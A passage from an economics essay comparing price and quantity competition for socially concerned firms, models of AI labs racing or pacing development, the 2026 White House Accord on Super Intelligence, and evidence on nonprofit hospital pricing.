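Firms that give away profit can survive even if their rivals cannot identify them, because they rely on buyers who pay extra. In the examples of concern for buyers, however, the firm gains only because its rivals know what it wants. If they mistake a firm with a weight of 0.2 for an ordinary one, it earns 0.106, while ordinary firms elsewhere earn 0.111. Hidden concern would therefore slowly disappear from a large population.

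Competition can instead favour social concern if investors or imitators compare a firm only with its direct rival. The firm with hidden concern earns 0.106 and its rival earns 0.086, so the concerned firm looks like the better business. Both firms have the same costs and sell at the same price, so whichever sells more earns more as long as that price is above cost. Selection by this comparison would favour ever greater concern, until both firms had a weight of 1/2 and neither made any profit.

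*Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026) tested selection experimentally. Participants competed for a prize by spending money, and those who spent more had a greater chance of winning. In earlier experiments of this kind, people had spent more than would maximize their profits. When the researchers replaced participants according to their performance, competition became less intense and came close to what evolutionary theory predicts for a small group. Replacement can therefore curb overspending by real people, but the experiment did not include players with a social objective.

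In the models, firms usually settle into their outputs before profits determine which objectives spread. A real firm bears the cost of its concern immediately, but its rivals may take years to recognize that concern and reduce their output. The firm could run out of money before then, even if its weight on consumers would eventually have been profitable. Moderate concern also helps here, because a small weight costs little while rivals are still learning.

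AI labs compete for investment and scarce talent as well as profit, and selection by investors and researchers may work differently from selection by profit. Becker expected most investors to buy shares in a socially minded company only at a lower price, which would leave a concerned lab with less to spend on computing. But investors who care about market share might favour a lab that values its users' gains, even if it values them enough to lower its profit, because putting more weight on consumers always increases sales. These investors would be less willing to fund a lab that held back to avoid harm. Such a lab could partly offset the lost investment if researchers who believe in its mission accept lower pay, much as Becker argued that managers who pursue social goals earn less. It would need enough of these researchers to make up for the investors it loses.

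## Whether firms compete on quantity or on price

Almost all the results so far, including those on survival, come from markets in which firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Many firms instead set a price and let buyers decide how much to buy. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who proposed it in 1883. A firm that values its customers' gains still competes harder here, but it earns less for doing so because its rival responds to a price cut by cutting its own price.

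### A price-setting example

If two firms sold identical goods at the same unit cost, each would undercut the other until the price fell to cost, and concern for buyers could lower it further only at a loss. The example therefore needs products that differ. Suppose that production costs nothing and that firm i sells

qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ + 0.5pⱼ,

where pᵢ is its own price and pⱼ is its rival's. A firm loses one unit of sales for each unit it adds to its price, and gains half a unit for each unit its rival adds.

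A profit maximizer charges (1 + 0.5pⱼ)/2. Two of them charge 0.667 each and earn 0.444. Now let firm 1 put a weight θ on consumer surplus. When it lowers its price, its own buyers save q₁ times the cut, and it counts a share θ of that saving. (Firm 2's buyers save nothing, because firm 1 takes firm 2's price as given. When firms choose quantities, extra output lowers the price for the rival's buyers too.) Firm 1's best price is then

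p₁ = (1 − θ)(1 + 0.5p₂)/(2 − θ).

| | Neither firm is concerned | Firm 1 has θ = 0.2 | Both have θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's price | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.571 |
| Firm 2's price | 0.667 | 0.647 | 0.571 |
| Firm 1's profit | 0.444 | 0.433 | 0.408 |
| Firm 2's profit | 0.444 | 0.419 | 0.408 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.889 | 0.957 | 1.020 |
| Total welfare | 1.778 | 1.808 | 1.837 |

If firm 2 kept its price at 0.667, firm 1 would charge 0.593 and earn 0.439, slightly less than before. But firm 2 lowers its price to win back some of the customers it lost, which further reduces firm 1's sales and leaves it with 0.433. Under quantity competition, the rival cut its output, and firm 1 gained more from that than it lost through its social concern. Under price competition, the rival's response adds to the loss. Even a very small weight reduces profit, because the loss from the rival's price cut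 is proportional to the weight and nothing offsets it.

The firms in the earlier example chose quantities and sold identical goods, so it differs from this one in two ways. To isolate the effect of choosing quantities instead of prices, one can keep the same two firms and the same buyers and let the firms choose quantities.

| Firm 1's weight | Quantity: firm 1's profit | Quantity: firm 2's profit | Price: firm 1's profit | Price: firm 2's profit |
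|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 0.1 | 0.482 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.432 |
| 0.2 | 0.478 | 0.439 | 0.433 | 0.419 |

A weight of 0.1 raises profit when the firms choose quantities and lowers it when they choose prices. A weight of 0.2 doesn't raise it in either case. Even when firms compete on quantity, much of the advantage disappears once the products differ, since concern raises profit only up to a weight of about 0.165 here, compared with 0.6 when the goods are identical.

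A sincerely concerned firm would cut its price anyway. It would still earn more than its direct rival, but less than it could without that concern. If only the most profitable firms across many separate markets survived, concerned firms would therefore disappear, though investors who compared such a firm only with its rival might still favour it.

### How alike the products are

As before, s measures how closely the products compete, from 0 for separate markets to 1 for identical goods, and it is 0.5 in the example. For any s between −1 and 1, Planer-Friedrich and Sahm solve the game in which profit-seeking owners choose θ. A negative s means the goods are complements, so selling more of one raises demand for the other. The table applies their formula to firms that compete on quantity, at prices pᵢ = 1 − qᵢ − s·qⱼ.

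| s | Weight each owner chooses | Profit without concern | Profit with concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.111 | 0.086 |
| 0.8 | 0.162 | 0.128 | 0.113 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| 0.2 | 0.017 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| −0.5 | 0.219 | 0.444 | 0.461 |

The weight falls as the products become less alike, as it did for firms that care only about their own customers, and for the same reason. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm allow only weights of zero or more, and find that under price competition owners choose zero at every value of s. If owners could choose a negative weight, the best one against an ordinary rival in the price-setting example would be about −0.14, which would commit the firm to a higher price.

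If each firm can choose only between no social concern and one fixed weight on it, firms that compete on price still choose no concern. When firms compete on quantity and s = 0.5, both adopt the weight if it is below about 0.145, only one does if it is between that value and 0.165, and neither does if it is higher.

In the example, price competition produces more total welfare than quantity competition, even though profit-seeking owners adopt concern only when firms compete on quantity. If both owners choose the weight of 0.080, total welfare is 1.727 under quantity competition, compared with 1.778 under price competition without any concern. Prices are lower to begin with when firms compete on price, and moderate concern does not close the gap. Quantity competition produces more welfare only if both quantity-setting firms have weights above 1/6 and the price-setting firms have none, and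 owners who want only profit would not choose weights that high. By contrast, *Why firms should care for consumers* (Ohnishi, 2023) reports that Nakamura (2013) found quantity competition more socially efficient than price competition in a market with one consumer-friendly firm.

Social concern may also partly determine whether firms compete on price or quantity, since firms might choose which of the two to commit to. *Corporate social responsibility and endogenous competition structure* (Matsumura and Ogawa, 2016) finds that two firms settle on price competition when one is much more socially concerned than the other, and on quantity competition when the difference is small.

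### Concern about harm can pay instead

Price competition also changes how counting harm affects a firm's profit. Suppose firm 1 ignores consumer surplus but values the damage from each unit it sells at δ = 0.1. It treats the damage like a production cost and raises its price to 0.72. Firm 2 gains customers, so it raises its own price to 0.68. Firm 1 then earns 0.446, slightly more than the 0.444 of an ordinary firm, and firm 2 earns 0.462. If the same firms competed on quantity, firm 2 would expand its output, and firm 1's profit would fall from 0.480 to 0.474.

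Hirose, Lee and Matsumura (2020), in *Noncooperative and Cooperative Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility*, find this pattern in a model of two firms that want only profit. Each firm can publicly commit to a cap on its total emissions. It must then pay to clean up any emissions above the cap, which makes extra output more expensive. Each firm adopts a cap on its own when they compete on price, because the cap softens competition, but neither does when they compete on quantity.

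Restraint is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity in an industry where firms set prices. Hirose and colleagues show that it can also leave society worse off, because the harm from higher prices may outweigh the benefit of lower emissions. A promise to limit emissions per unit of output restricts competition less than a promise to cap total emissions, because the permitted total grows as the firm sells more.

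### Complementary goods and network effects

Computer hardware and software are complements. When one firm sells more hardware, buyers will pay more for software, so the software maker produces more too, and the same holds in reverse. Under quantity competition, each firm ignores the benefit that its output brings to the other, and both would earn more if both produced more. Concern for buyers partly corrects this. In the last row of the table, both owners choose a weight of 0.219 and each firm's profit rises from 0.444 to 0.461, so choosing concern is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

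Ohnishi studies the same market with both firms using the same weight and finds that profits rise until the weight reaches 1, where each firm earns 0.5. Owners who choose their weights separately choose much lower ones, because each firm bears the cost of its extra output while the other firm gets much of the benefit.

If the makers of complements set prices, the dilemma returns in a different form. At s = −0.5, each earns 0.480 if neither has any concern and 0.489 if both have a weight of 0.1. If only one has it, the other raises its price in response to the stronger demand and earns 0.494, while the concerned firm earns 0.475. Each owner therefore prefers no concern, although both would gain if both adopted some.

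A network effect arises when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, as a telephone does. *Profitability of corporate social responsibility in network industries* (Fanti and Buccella, 2017) adds this effect to the model with identical goods and quantity competition. Each unit buyers expect the firms to sell raises the price buyers will pay by n, a number between 0 and 1. Firms take these expectations as given when they choose output, so they ignore the extra demand a larger network would create. A concerned firm sells more for its buyers' sake, and buyers come to expect the larger network.

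In Fanti and Buccella's equations, owners choose a weight of 0.29 when n = 0.5, and profits fall from 0.250 to 0.207. When n = 0.8, they choose 0.38, and profits rise from 0.510 to 0.588. Concern raises both firms' profits only when n is above about 0.73, which requires a very strong network effect. Fanti and Buccella leave price competition in markets with network effects for later work.

### Which mode fits AI labs

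AI labs choose both quantities and prices. They arrange for chips and data centres long before they know how many customers they will have, which resembles choosing a quantity. They then set prices for subscriptions and for access by other companies' software, and they can change these prices within a day.

*Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) is the standard model of firms that choose quantities before prices. Two firms decide how much to produce, and once each knows the other's amount, they compete on price. The outcome is the same as if they had competed on quantity alone. A firm with nothing more to sell cannot gain customers by cutting its price, so the price settles where buyers take exactly what the firms have. *The Kreps-Scheinkman game in mixed duopolies* (Bakó and Tasnádi, 2014) shows that this also holds when one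 of the firms is state-owned. This is the closest result to a market with a socially concerned firm.

How well the result applies to AI depends on how firmly capacity limits sales. Boccard and Wauthy (2000), in *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes*, let firms produce beyond their capacity at an extra cost of u per unit. With demand of 1 − p and free capacity, two firms charge the Cournot price of 1/3 if u is at least 1/3. If u is lower, the price falls to u. At u = 0.1, for example, the price is 0.1 and the firms sell 0.9 units between them, close to what they would sell at cost. (The model assumes that the buyers with the highest valuations get the cheaper firm's units first, an assumption that other economists have criticized.)

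For an AI lab, u is the cost of serving more users than it planned for. It is high when chips are scarce and every data centre is full, and low if the lab can rent spare computing power at short notice or make its models cheaper to run so that the same chips serve more people. A lab can also move chips from research to customers, in which case u includes the value of the research it gives up. A lab that cares a great deal about staying ahead would value that research highly, so its capacity for customers would be a firmer limit than its total stock of chips suggests.

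Price cuts are weak evidence that labs compete on price. A lab might lower its prices because a rival did, but also because its models have become cheaper to run, which would lower prices under either kind of competition. Large purchases of capacity are equally weak evidence that labs compete on quantity, since a lab may want the chips to train new models rather than to sell more of its current ones. Subscriptions blur the distinction further. A customer who pays a fixed monthly fee pays nothing extra for another question, so the lab limits use by rationing it, which is a choice of quantity.

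Rivals' responses would be better evidence. If quantity competition describes the labs well, rivals should plan for less capacity when one lab visibly commits to more for its customers. If they plan for more instead, the usual argument that social concern is profitable fails, even though the labs are choosing quantities. Rivals might expand because they see the commitment as a move in the research race, or because complementary products and network effects make a larger market more valuable to everyone.

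By announcing their capacity, firms could influence customers as well as rivals. Buccella, Fanti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Corporate social responsibility and network externalities* that outsiders can infer a firm's planned output from its announced investment in new plants. In their model, network effects give profit-maximizing firms a reason to make credible announcements, because buyers will pay more if they expect a larger network. Firms with strong social concerns have less reason to do so, since they already produce so much that expanding further lowers the price too far.

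Whether labs compete on quantity or on price may also differ between parts of the industry and over time. Concern for users is most likely to be profitable for labs that have little spare computing power and whose customers see their models as close substitutes for rivals' models. If capacity later outgrew demand, these labs would compete mainly on price, and concern for users would no longer be profitable.

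## Whether concerned rivals find it easier to hold back together

In most of the models so far, firms choose their quantities or prices as if they would meet only once. Rivals that meet year after year can punish each other, which lets them hold back together without an agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. It normally harms buyers by raising prices, but a joint slowdown by AI labs could rely on the same mechanism. Social concern can make such restraint easier or harder, depending on whether firms care about the good or the harm their products do.

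### How much patience collusion takes

In the two-firm market, each firm earns 1/8 per period if they split the monopoly output and 1/9 if they compete. A firm that cheats by producing more than its half earns 9/64 until its rival responds. Suppose both firms follow a grim trigger strategy, in which each keeps to its half as long as the other does and competes permanently after any breach. Cheating then raises a firm's profit by 1/64 once and lowers it by 1/72 in every later period.

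Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. A dollar in every later period is worth d/(1 − d) today, so neither firm cheats if

(1/72) × d/(1 − d) ≥ 1/64,

which means that d must be at least 9/17, or about 0.529. This is the critical discount factor, the least patience that sustains collusion. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a dollar takes about 13 years to lose that much of its value. Two firms that see each other's sales every year therefore have far more patience than they need, and their collusion is more likely to fail because a new firm enters or because cheating goes unnoticed.

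Now let both firms put a weight θ on consumer surplus. If they collude to serve their new objectives, they sell 1/(2(1 − θ)) in total, while competition leads them to sell 2/(3 − 2θ). The same calculation gives a critical factor of

d = N/(2N − 1), where N = (3 − 2θ)².

| Weight of both firms | Total output if they compete | Total output if they collude | Each firm's gain from colluding | Critical discount factor |
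|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.0139 | 0.529 |
| 0.2 | 0.769 | 0.625 | 0.0083 | 0.540 |
| 0.4 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.0017 | 0.558 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |

As θ rises, the firms need only slightly more patience to collude, but they gain much less from it. At θ = 0.4 the gain is an eighth of what it is at θ = 0, so any legal risk would probably deter them. At θ = 1/2 they gain nothing. If one firm sells a little more, the price falls and its rival loses revenue, but the rival also values half of what buyers save, and the two amounts cancel. Neither firm then minds if the other expands, and the price equals cost whether they collude or not.

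Lambertini and Tampieri (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Firms' Ability to Collude*, study collusion between two firms in a polluting market. They find that when firms give weight to consumer surplus, this favours competition under both full collusion and partial collusion, in which firms restrict output by less than they would jointly like. Taking pollution into account has no effect under full collusion but makes partial collusion more restrictive.

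A version of the two-firm market shows how that can happen. Suppose neither firm counts consumer surplus, but each counts 0.1 in damage from every unit sold, whether its own or its rival's. Each firm's gain from full collusion is then 0.0200, compared with 0.0139 for an ordinary firm. The temptation to cheat is larger by the same proportion, so the critical discount factor stays at 0.529. Firms with a discount factor of only 0.3 are too impatient for full collusion, but they can sustain a smaller cut in output. The concerned firms start from a lower total output and can still cut it by more, from 0.600 to 0.490, while ordinary firms can cut theirs from 0.667 to 0.575.

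Something similar should hold for AI labs. A lab that cares about its technology's benefits to people gives up some of them in any joint slowdown, while concern about the danger gives a lab more to gain from one. Gan used a common rule to show how much three labs could gain by slowing down together, but assumed that something bound them to follow it.

### Stopping only if the other stops

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and model two firms in that position.

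Each firm's technology advances at a steady speed until the firm stops developing it, after which the firm can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can occur, at a rate that depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both have stopped, the disaster can no longer occur, and they keep earning from what they have built.

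If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends. A firm whose rival has already stopped continues only as long as further progress would raise its profit by a larger percentage than the hazard. Once the two firms reach the point where this no longer holds, either can stop, knowing that the other will see it and stop too. Competing firms still take the technology further than a monopolist would. With one set of values from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm whose rival never started would stop after 1.9 units of progress, while two competing firms might go as far as 3.5.

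Delay in seeing the rival's stop changes this. In another of their examples, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, so a race would last about one unit on average before disaster struck. For each dollar of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 dollars, racing for ever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone while the rival races on for ever is worth 0.74. A firm that stops first is therefore betting that its rival will notice and respond before a disaster. If the average delay is longer than 15 units, the bet is a bad one, and both firms may race until disaster even though each would rather they both stopped. (Equilibria in which they do stop also exist.)

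A delay of fifteen units is very long when a disaster takes about one unit. The bet remains worthwhile for so long because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. But even with a shorter delay, each firm would rather stop second, so both hold out for a while. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose, in the same example, that the average delay is two units and each firm thinks its rival may be an unreasonable firm that never stops. If each puts the chance that its rival is reasonable below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are reasonable. Between 9 and 17 per cent, two reasonable firms may stop at once or race for ever. Above 17 per cent, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two reasonable firms become unlikely to race for ever. At 50 per cent,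 the chance that they do is at most 4.4 per cent.

These thresholds are low because the example is so dangerous. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, a firm would have less to fear from racing, so it would need more trust in its rival before it stopped. The same equations show that every equilibrium would then end in disaster if each firm put the chance that its rival is reasonable below about 38 per cent.

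Faster detection does not always help, because a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is reasonable. If the average detection delay is three units, both can stop together. If it is one unit, each would rather wait for the other to stop first, so they race forever. If it is half a unit, the rival would respond so quickly that stopping first is worthwhile again.

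Labs that share a concern about danger would therefore find it easier to hold back only if each believed that the others were concerned too. A lab that races because it thinks its rivals are reckless has, in effect, already judged that a rival is unlikely to be reasonable.

### Pacing with the threat of a race

A permanent stop is drastic, and most proposals are for slower development. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each choose any speed between a standstill and a maximum, and change it at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady speed. There is danger only when the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, so firms that "pace", or move at the speed of safety research, face no risk.

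Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20 per cent a year, while its rival's progress lowers it by 10 per cent. Safety research moves at half that speed, and the hazard is constant once technology is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year, and if both pace, by 5 per cent. Racing therefore adds five percentage points of growth, so when the hazard is below 5 per cent a year, racing is better than pacing even for the two firms jointly.

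Racing adds ten points to a firm's growth (half of 20), at its rival's expense. If the hazard is above 10 per cent, a leading firm would slow down at least briefly even against a rival that always raced, so endless racing is not an equilibrium. If the hazard is between 5 and 10 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm races if it expects the other to race and paces if it expects the other to pace.

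| Speed of safety research | Firms race if the hazard is below | Endless racing is not an equilibrium if the hazard is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of maximum | 8% a year | 16% a year |
| 50% of maximum | 5% a year | 10% a year |
| 80% of maximum | 2% a year | 4% a year |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the speed of that research give up less growth. In the middle range, a grim trigger can sustain pacing as it sustains a cartel. Both firms pace until one departs, and then both race permanently. Each firm sees the other's progress at once, so a cheating firm gains little before its rival responds. Pacing is therefore sustainable whenever both firms prefer it to racing together.

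Real labs, however, use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag during which a firm's progress stays hidden and earns nothing. A firm that secretly raced for a year would gain a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress and could keep it in the race that followed. If firms discount the future at 30 per cent a year, their equations imply that firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 10 months at a hazard of 6 per cent, two years at 7 per cent and six years at 9 per cent. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

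The firms in this model care only about profit. In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh remark that if firms counted any of the losses to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer cases in which firms always race. They do not work this out, but the example gives a rough sense of the effect's size. If a firm counted losses to others equal to its own, it would treat a disaster as twice as large a loss, and it would prefer joint pacing at any hazard above 2.5 per cent instead of 5.

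Concern for the technology's benefits has the opposite effect. If each firm also counted its users' gains, so that what it valued grew by 14 per cent a year instead of 10 under joint racing, the firms would prefer to pace only if the hazard exceeded 7 per cent. The split that Lambertini and Tampieri found for cartels therefore seems to apply to pacing too. A lab with both concerns could prefer either pacing or racing, depending on how it weighs them and how dangerous it believes the technology is.

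### More than two labs

Both these models have only two firms. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that allows any number of firms. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and a catastrophe becomes more likely. As in Tan's model, firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

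In this model, if one firm convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. But in the quantity game, a firm that holds back leads its rivals to expand. Which response a concerned lab can expect probably depends on how much of its rivals' haste comes from fear of falling behind, since a slower competitor reduces that fear but also leaves more of the market to win.

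### What the labs have agreed to

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a three-step plan for slowing down. Frontier labs would first give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Their governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei reported in November that they had begun work.

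Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators inside labs so that rivals learn of a lab's progress sooner. This can work if the evaluators' reports reach those rivals. Anthropic's evaluators give other labs more reason to trust it, but Anthropic learns more about those labs' hidden models only if they admit evaluators too.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon endorsed the idea of pacing. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Such statements are easy to make, but they can matter when racing and pacing are both equilibria, because each lab then does what it expects the others to do. By October, Altman was arguing against Anthropic's call for slower development, which made the endorsements less reassuring.

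On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
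- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

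The Accord could still work without legal force, since firms in the models hold back because of how their rivals would respond. The more serious gap is that it sets no pace. The auditors can report that a lab's controls are weak, but not that it is going too fast. The labs have not agreed on what too fast would be, so a rival has no breach to respond to.

If the labs agreed on a pace, they might break American antitrust law. It generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and an agreement to delay better models could look much like that. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Tacit restraint, in which each lab matches the others' speed without an agreement, carries less legal risk. But labs would have to guess the intended pace from one another's conduct, and the more openly they discussed it, the more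 their restraint would resemble a cartel.

Legislation would avoid this problem, because a law that binds every lab is not an agreement among them. Labs would also have less need to trust each other if the government could detect violations. In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. The last two would set a pace, which the Accord does not do. But this is an early outline, and an American law would not bind labs abroad.

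Amodei's third step, coordination with China, has made less progress. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal, although Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. In the pacing model, the danger depends on whichever developer is furthest ahead, so American labs could reduce it for a while by slowing down alone. Once Chinese labs caught up, the slowdown would give no protection unless they joined it.

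### Whether pacing serves the incumbents

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics such as Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The economics of cartels lends this warning some support, since rivals that restrict output together usually gain at their customers' expense. A public reason such as safety would make the restriction easier to defend. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

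Bueno de Mesquita replies that firms may call for common rules out of self-interest rather than public-minded restraint, because such rules reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep up with rivals. This explains why a self-interested lab might sincerely want regulation, but it does not show that the regulation would be good for newcomers. Dziuda even suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, which is close to what the critics fear.

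In the pacing example, profit alone gives the firms little reason to slow down, since their profits grow faster when both race. They pace only because a disaster would end those profits. But the example leaves out the cost of development. Labs that spend billions on each new model could save a lot of money by slowing down together, even if the danger were small.

Who gains depends largely on the kind of rule. In the pacing model, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may slow down and wait. A speed limit that applied only at the frontier would likewise let smaller labs close the gap, at the leaders' expense. Large companies can bear the costs of audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones, so these requirements are more likely to protect incumbents if they apply to every developer. Amodei's outline contains both kinds of rule, so who gains depends heavily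 on how far behind the frontier a lab must be to be exempt from the requirements.

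## How nonprofit hospitals and consumer cooperatives compete

Nonprofit hospitals and consumer cooperatives (shops owned by their customers) state a social purpose and have competed with profit-seeking firms for generations. The models imply that if they act on that purpose, they should produce more than their rivals and use their market power less. Nonprofit hospitals tend to be large and to spend heavily on research, but most studies find that they raise prices when competition weakens, much as other hospitals do. The most detailed study of a consumer cooperative found that it set prices like a profit maximizer.

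### What a nonprofit hospital might want

A nonprofit organization can earn a profit but cannot pay it out to owners, and economists disagree about what it pursues instead. Joseph Newhouse suggested in 1970 that hospital managers value both the quantity and quality of care, and provide as much of each as their budget allows. Such managers would lean towards high-quality care, as Malani, Philipson and David (2003) explain in *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector*.

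In *Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector*, Philipson and Lakdawalla (2001) put profit back into the hospital's objective alongside output. They show that a hospital that values each treatment for its own sake acts like a profit maximizer that receives a higher price or, equivalently, has lower costs. Unlike the socially concerned firm of the earlier models, this hospital values its own output rather than what buyers save when the price falls.

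Suppose that treating q patients costs 50 + q²/2, so one more patient costs about q, and that the market price is 10 however many patients a single hospital treats. A profit maximizer treats 10 patients and breaks even. A nonprofit that values each treatment at 2 in addition to the price treats 12.

| | Profit maximizer | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 10 |
| Patients treated | 10 | 12 |
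| Cost of the last patient | 10 | 12 |
| Average cost | 10 | 10.17 |
| Profit | 0 | −2 |

Both hospitals use the same technology and neither wastes anything. The nonprofit has higher costs only because it takes on patients whose treatment costs more than the price. Donations or tax breaks have to cover its loss. If there were enough such nonprofits to treat everyone, and donors kept paying, they could push the price down to 8 and no profit maximizer would stay in the market. Philipson and Lakdawalla see something similar in American universities, most of which do not cover faculty salaries from tuition.

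Both hospitals in the example charge 10, so a researcher who compared only their prices would wrongly conclude that they had the same aims. Real nonprofits match this example fairly well. According to Philipson and Lakdawalla, nonprofit and for-profit firms in the same industry tend to charge the same price for output of the same quality, but the nonprofits are larger, have higher unit costs and often do more research. Nonprofit hospitals and nursing homes also employ more staff per day of care. The theory also explains the research, since a saving on each treatment is worth more to a hospital that provides more treatments.

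Other motives could produce the same pattern. A hospital's board may value equipment for its prestige. If it values a scanner's prestige at $200,000, it treats a million-dollar scanner as though it cost $800,000, and it may buy more scanners than its patients need. Heavy investment in technology is therefore poor evidence of concern for patients. Malani and colleagues report an estimate that nonprofits carry out about a fifth of American research and development, but this includes universities, which receive public money for that work.

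In 1973, Mark Pauly and Michael Redisch proposed that doctors may run a nonprofit hospital as a partnership, despite its charitable charter, and choose its staff and output to maximize their own joint income. They can do this because they know more about medicine than anyone else in the hospital, and no owner with a claim on the profit has reason to challenge their decisions.

Malani and colleagues reviewed the evidence on health care and found that very few studies examined outcomes on which these theories differ. If forced to choose, the reviewers would pick the theories based on altruism, though with many caveats.

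Friedman objects that a hospital that cared only about patients would not mind who treated them, so it could seek profit and use the money to buy care for the poor from the most efficient provider. One reply is that managers want the satisfaction of serving people themselves. Another is that a hospital can find needy patients and judge the quality of their care more easily than an outside buyer can. Only the first reply implies a wish to be the one who helps, the same motive that made a concerned firm compete so hard in the research race.

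Frank and Salkever's *Altruism, Rivalry, and Crowding Out in the Nonprofit Firm's Supply of Charity* models how a nonprofit hospital responds when other hospitals give more free care. In the model, a hospital with ordinary preferences and little change in its income gives less, because the need is smaller. Rivalry between hospitals over who provides the charity can weaken that response.

### The dispute over hospital mergers

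American hospitals carried out about a thousand mergers in the 1990s. The industry had some five thousand community hospitals, about 60 per cent of them nonprofit, and courts had to decide whether nonprofit status made a merger harmless. William Lynk argued that it might in *Nonprofit Hospital Mergers and the Exercise of Market Power* (1995). He compared hospital prices across Californian markets and found that nonprofit hospitals charged less in more concentrated markets.

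The following year, the Federal Trade Commission tried to stop Butterworth and Blodgett, the two largest hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan, from merging. The judge accepted that the merged hospital would have market power but allowed the merger, relying partly on Lynk's findings. He also gave weight to the hospitals' promise to restrain their prices and to the business leaders on their boards, whose companies paid for much of the area's care. His reliance on the business leaders had some economic basis, because a hospital run by the people who pay its bills resembles a consumer cooperative, but people without an employer's insurance had no such representatives.

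Two replies to Lynk appeared in 1999. David Dranove and Richard Ludwick re-examined his analysis and found that his conclusion did not hold under reasonable changes to the method. Emmett Keeler, Glenn Melnick and Jack Zwanziger studied Californian hospitals from 1986 to 1994 and found that both nonprofit and for-profit hospitals charged more where they faced less competition, and that this price difference grew over the period. Insurers were bargaining harder over prices in those years, so the number of competing hospitals probably began to affect prices more.

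But comparing prices across markets gives only weak evidence for either side. Duarte Filho (2022), in *Essays on Firm Conduct*, points out that researchers cannot easily measure market power from concentration, and that a correlation between concentration and price has more than one possible interpretation. For example, a well-run hospital might attract most of the patients in its area and also charge less because its costs are low. Its prices would then look restrained even if it sought only profit.

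Hospitals also choose their legal status. In *Nonprofit Production and Competition*, Lakdawalla and Philipson (1998) argue that an owner gives up more by choosing nonprofit status where competition is weak, because potential profits are higher there. They find signs of this in data on long-term care in US states from 1989 to 1994. The owners who choose nonprofit status in a profitable market may therefore be the ones who care least about money. If so, their low prices are weak evidence of what an average nonprofit would do after a merger gave it market power.

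One way to reduce this problem is to follow an organization that changes its status. Leemore Dafny (2019) studied nonprofit Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers that became for-profit in 11 American states. Where the converting insurer had a large market share, it raised its premiums, and so did its rivals. This is some of the best evidence that a nonprofit can hold down other firms' prices as well as its own. But managers choose whether and when to convert, and they may do so when they already expect to raise premiums.

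### What hospitals do with market power

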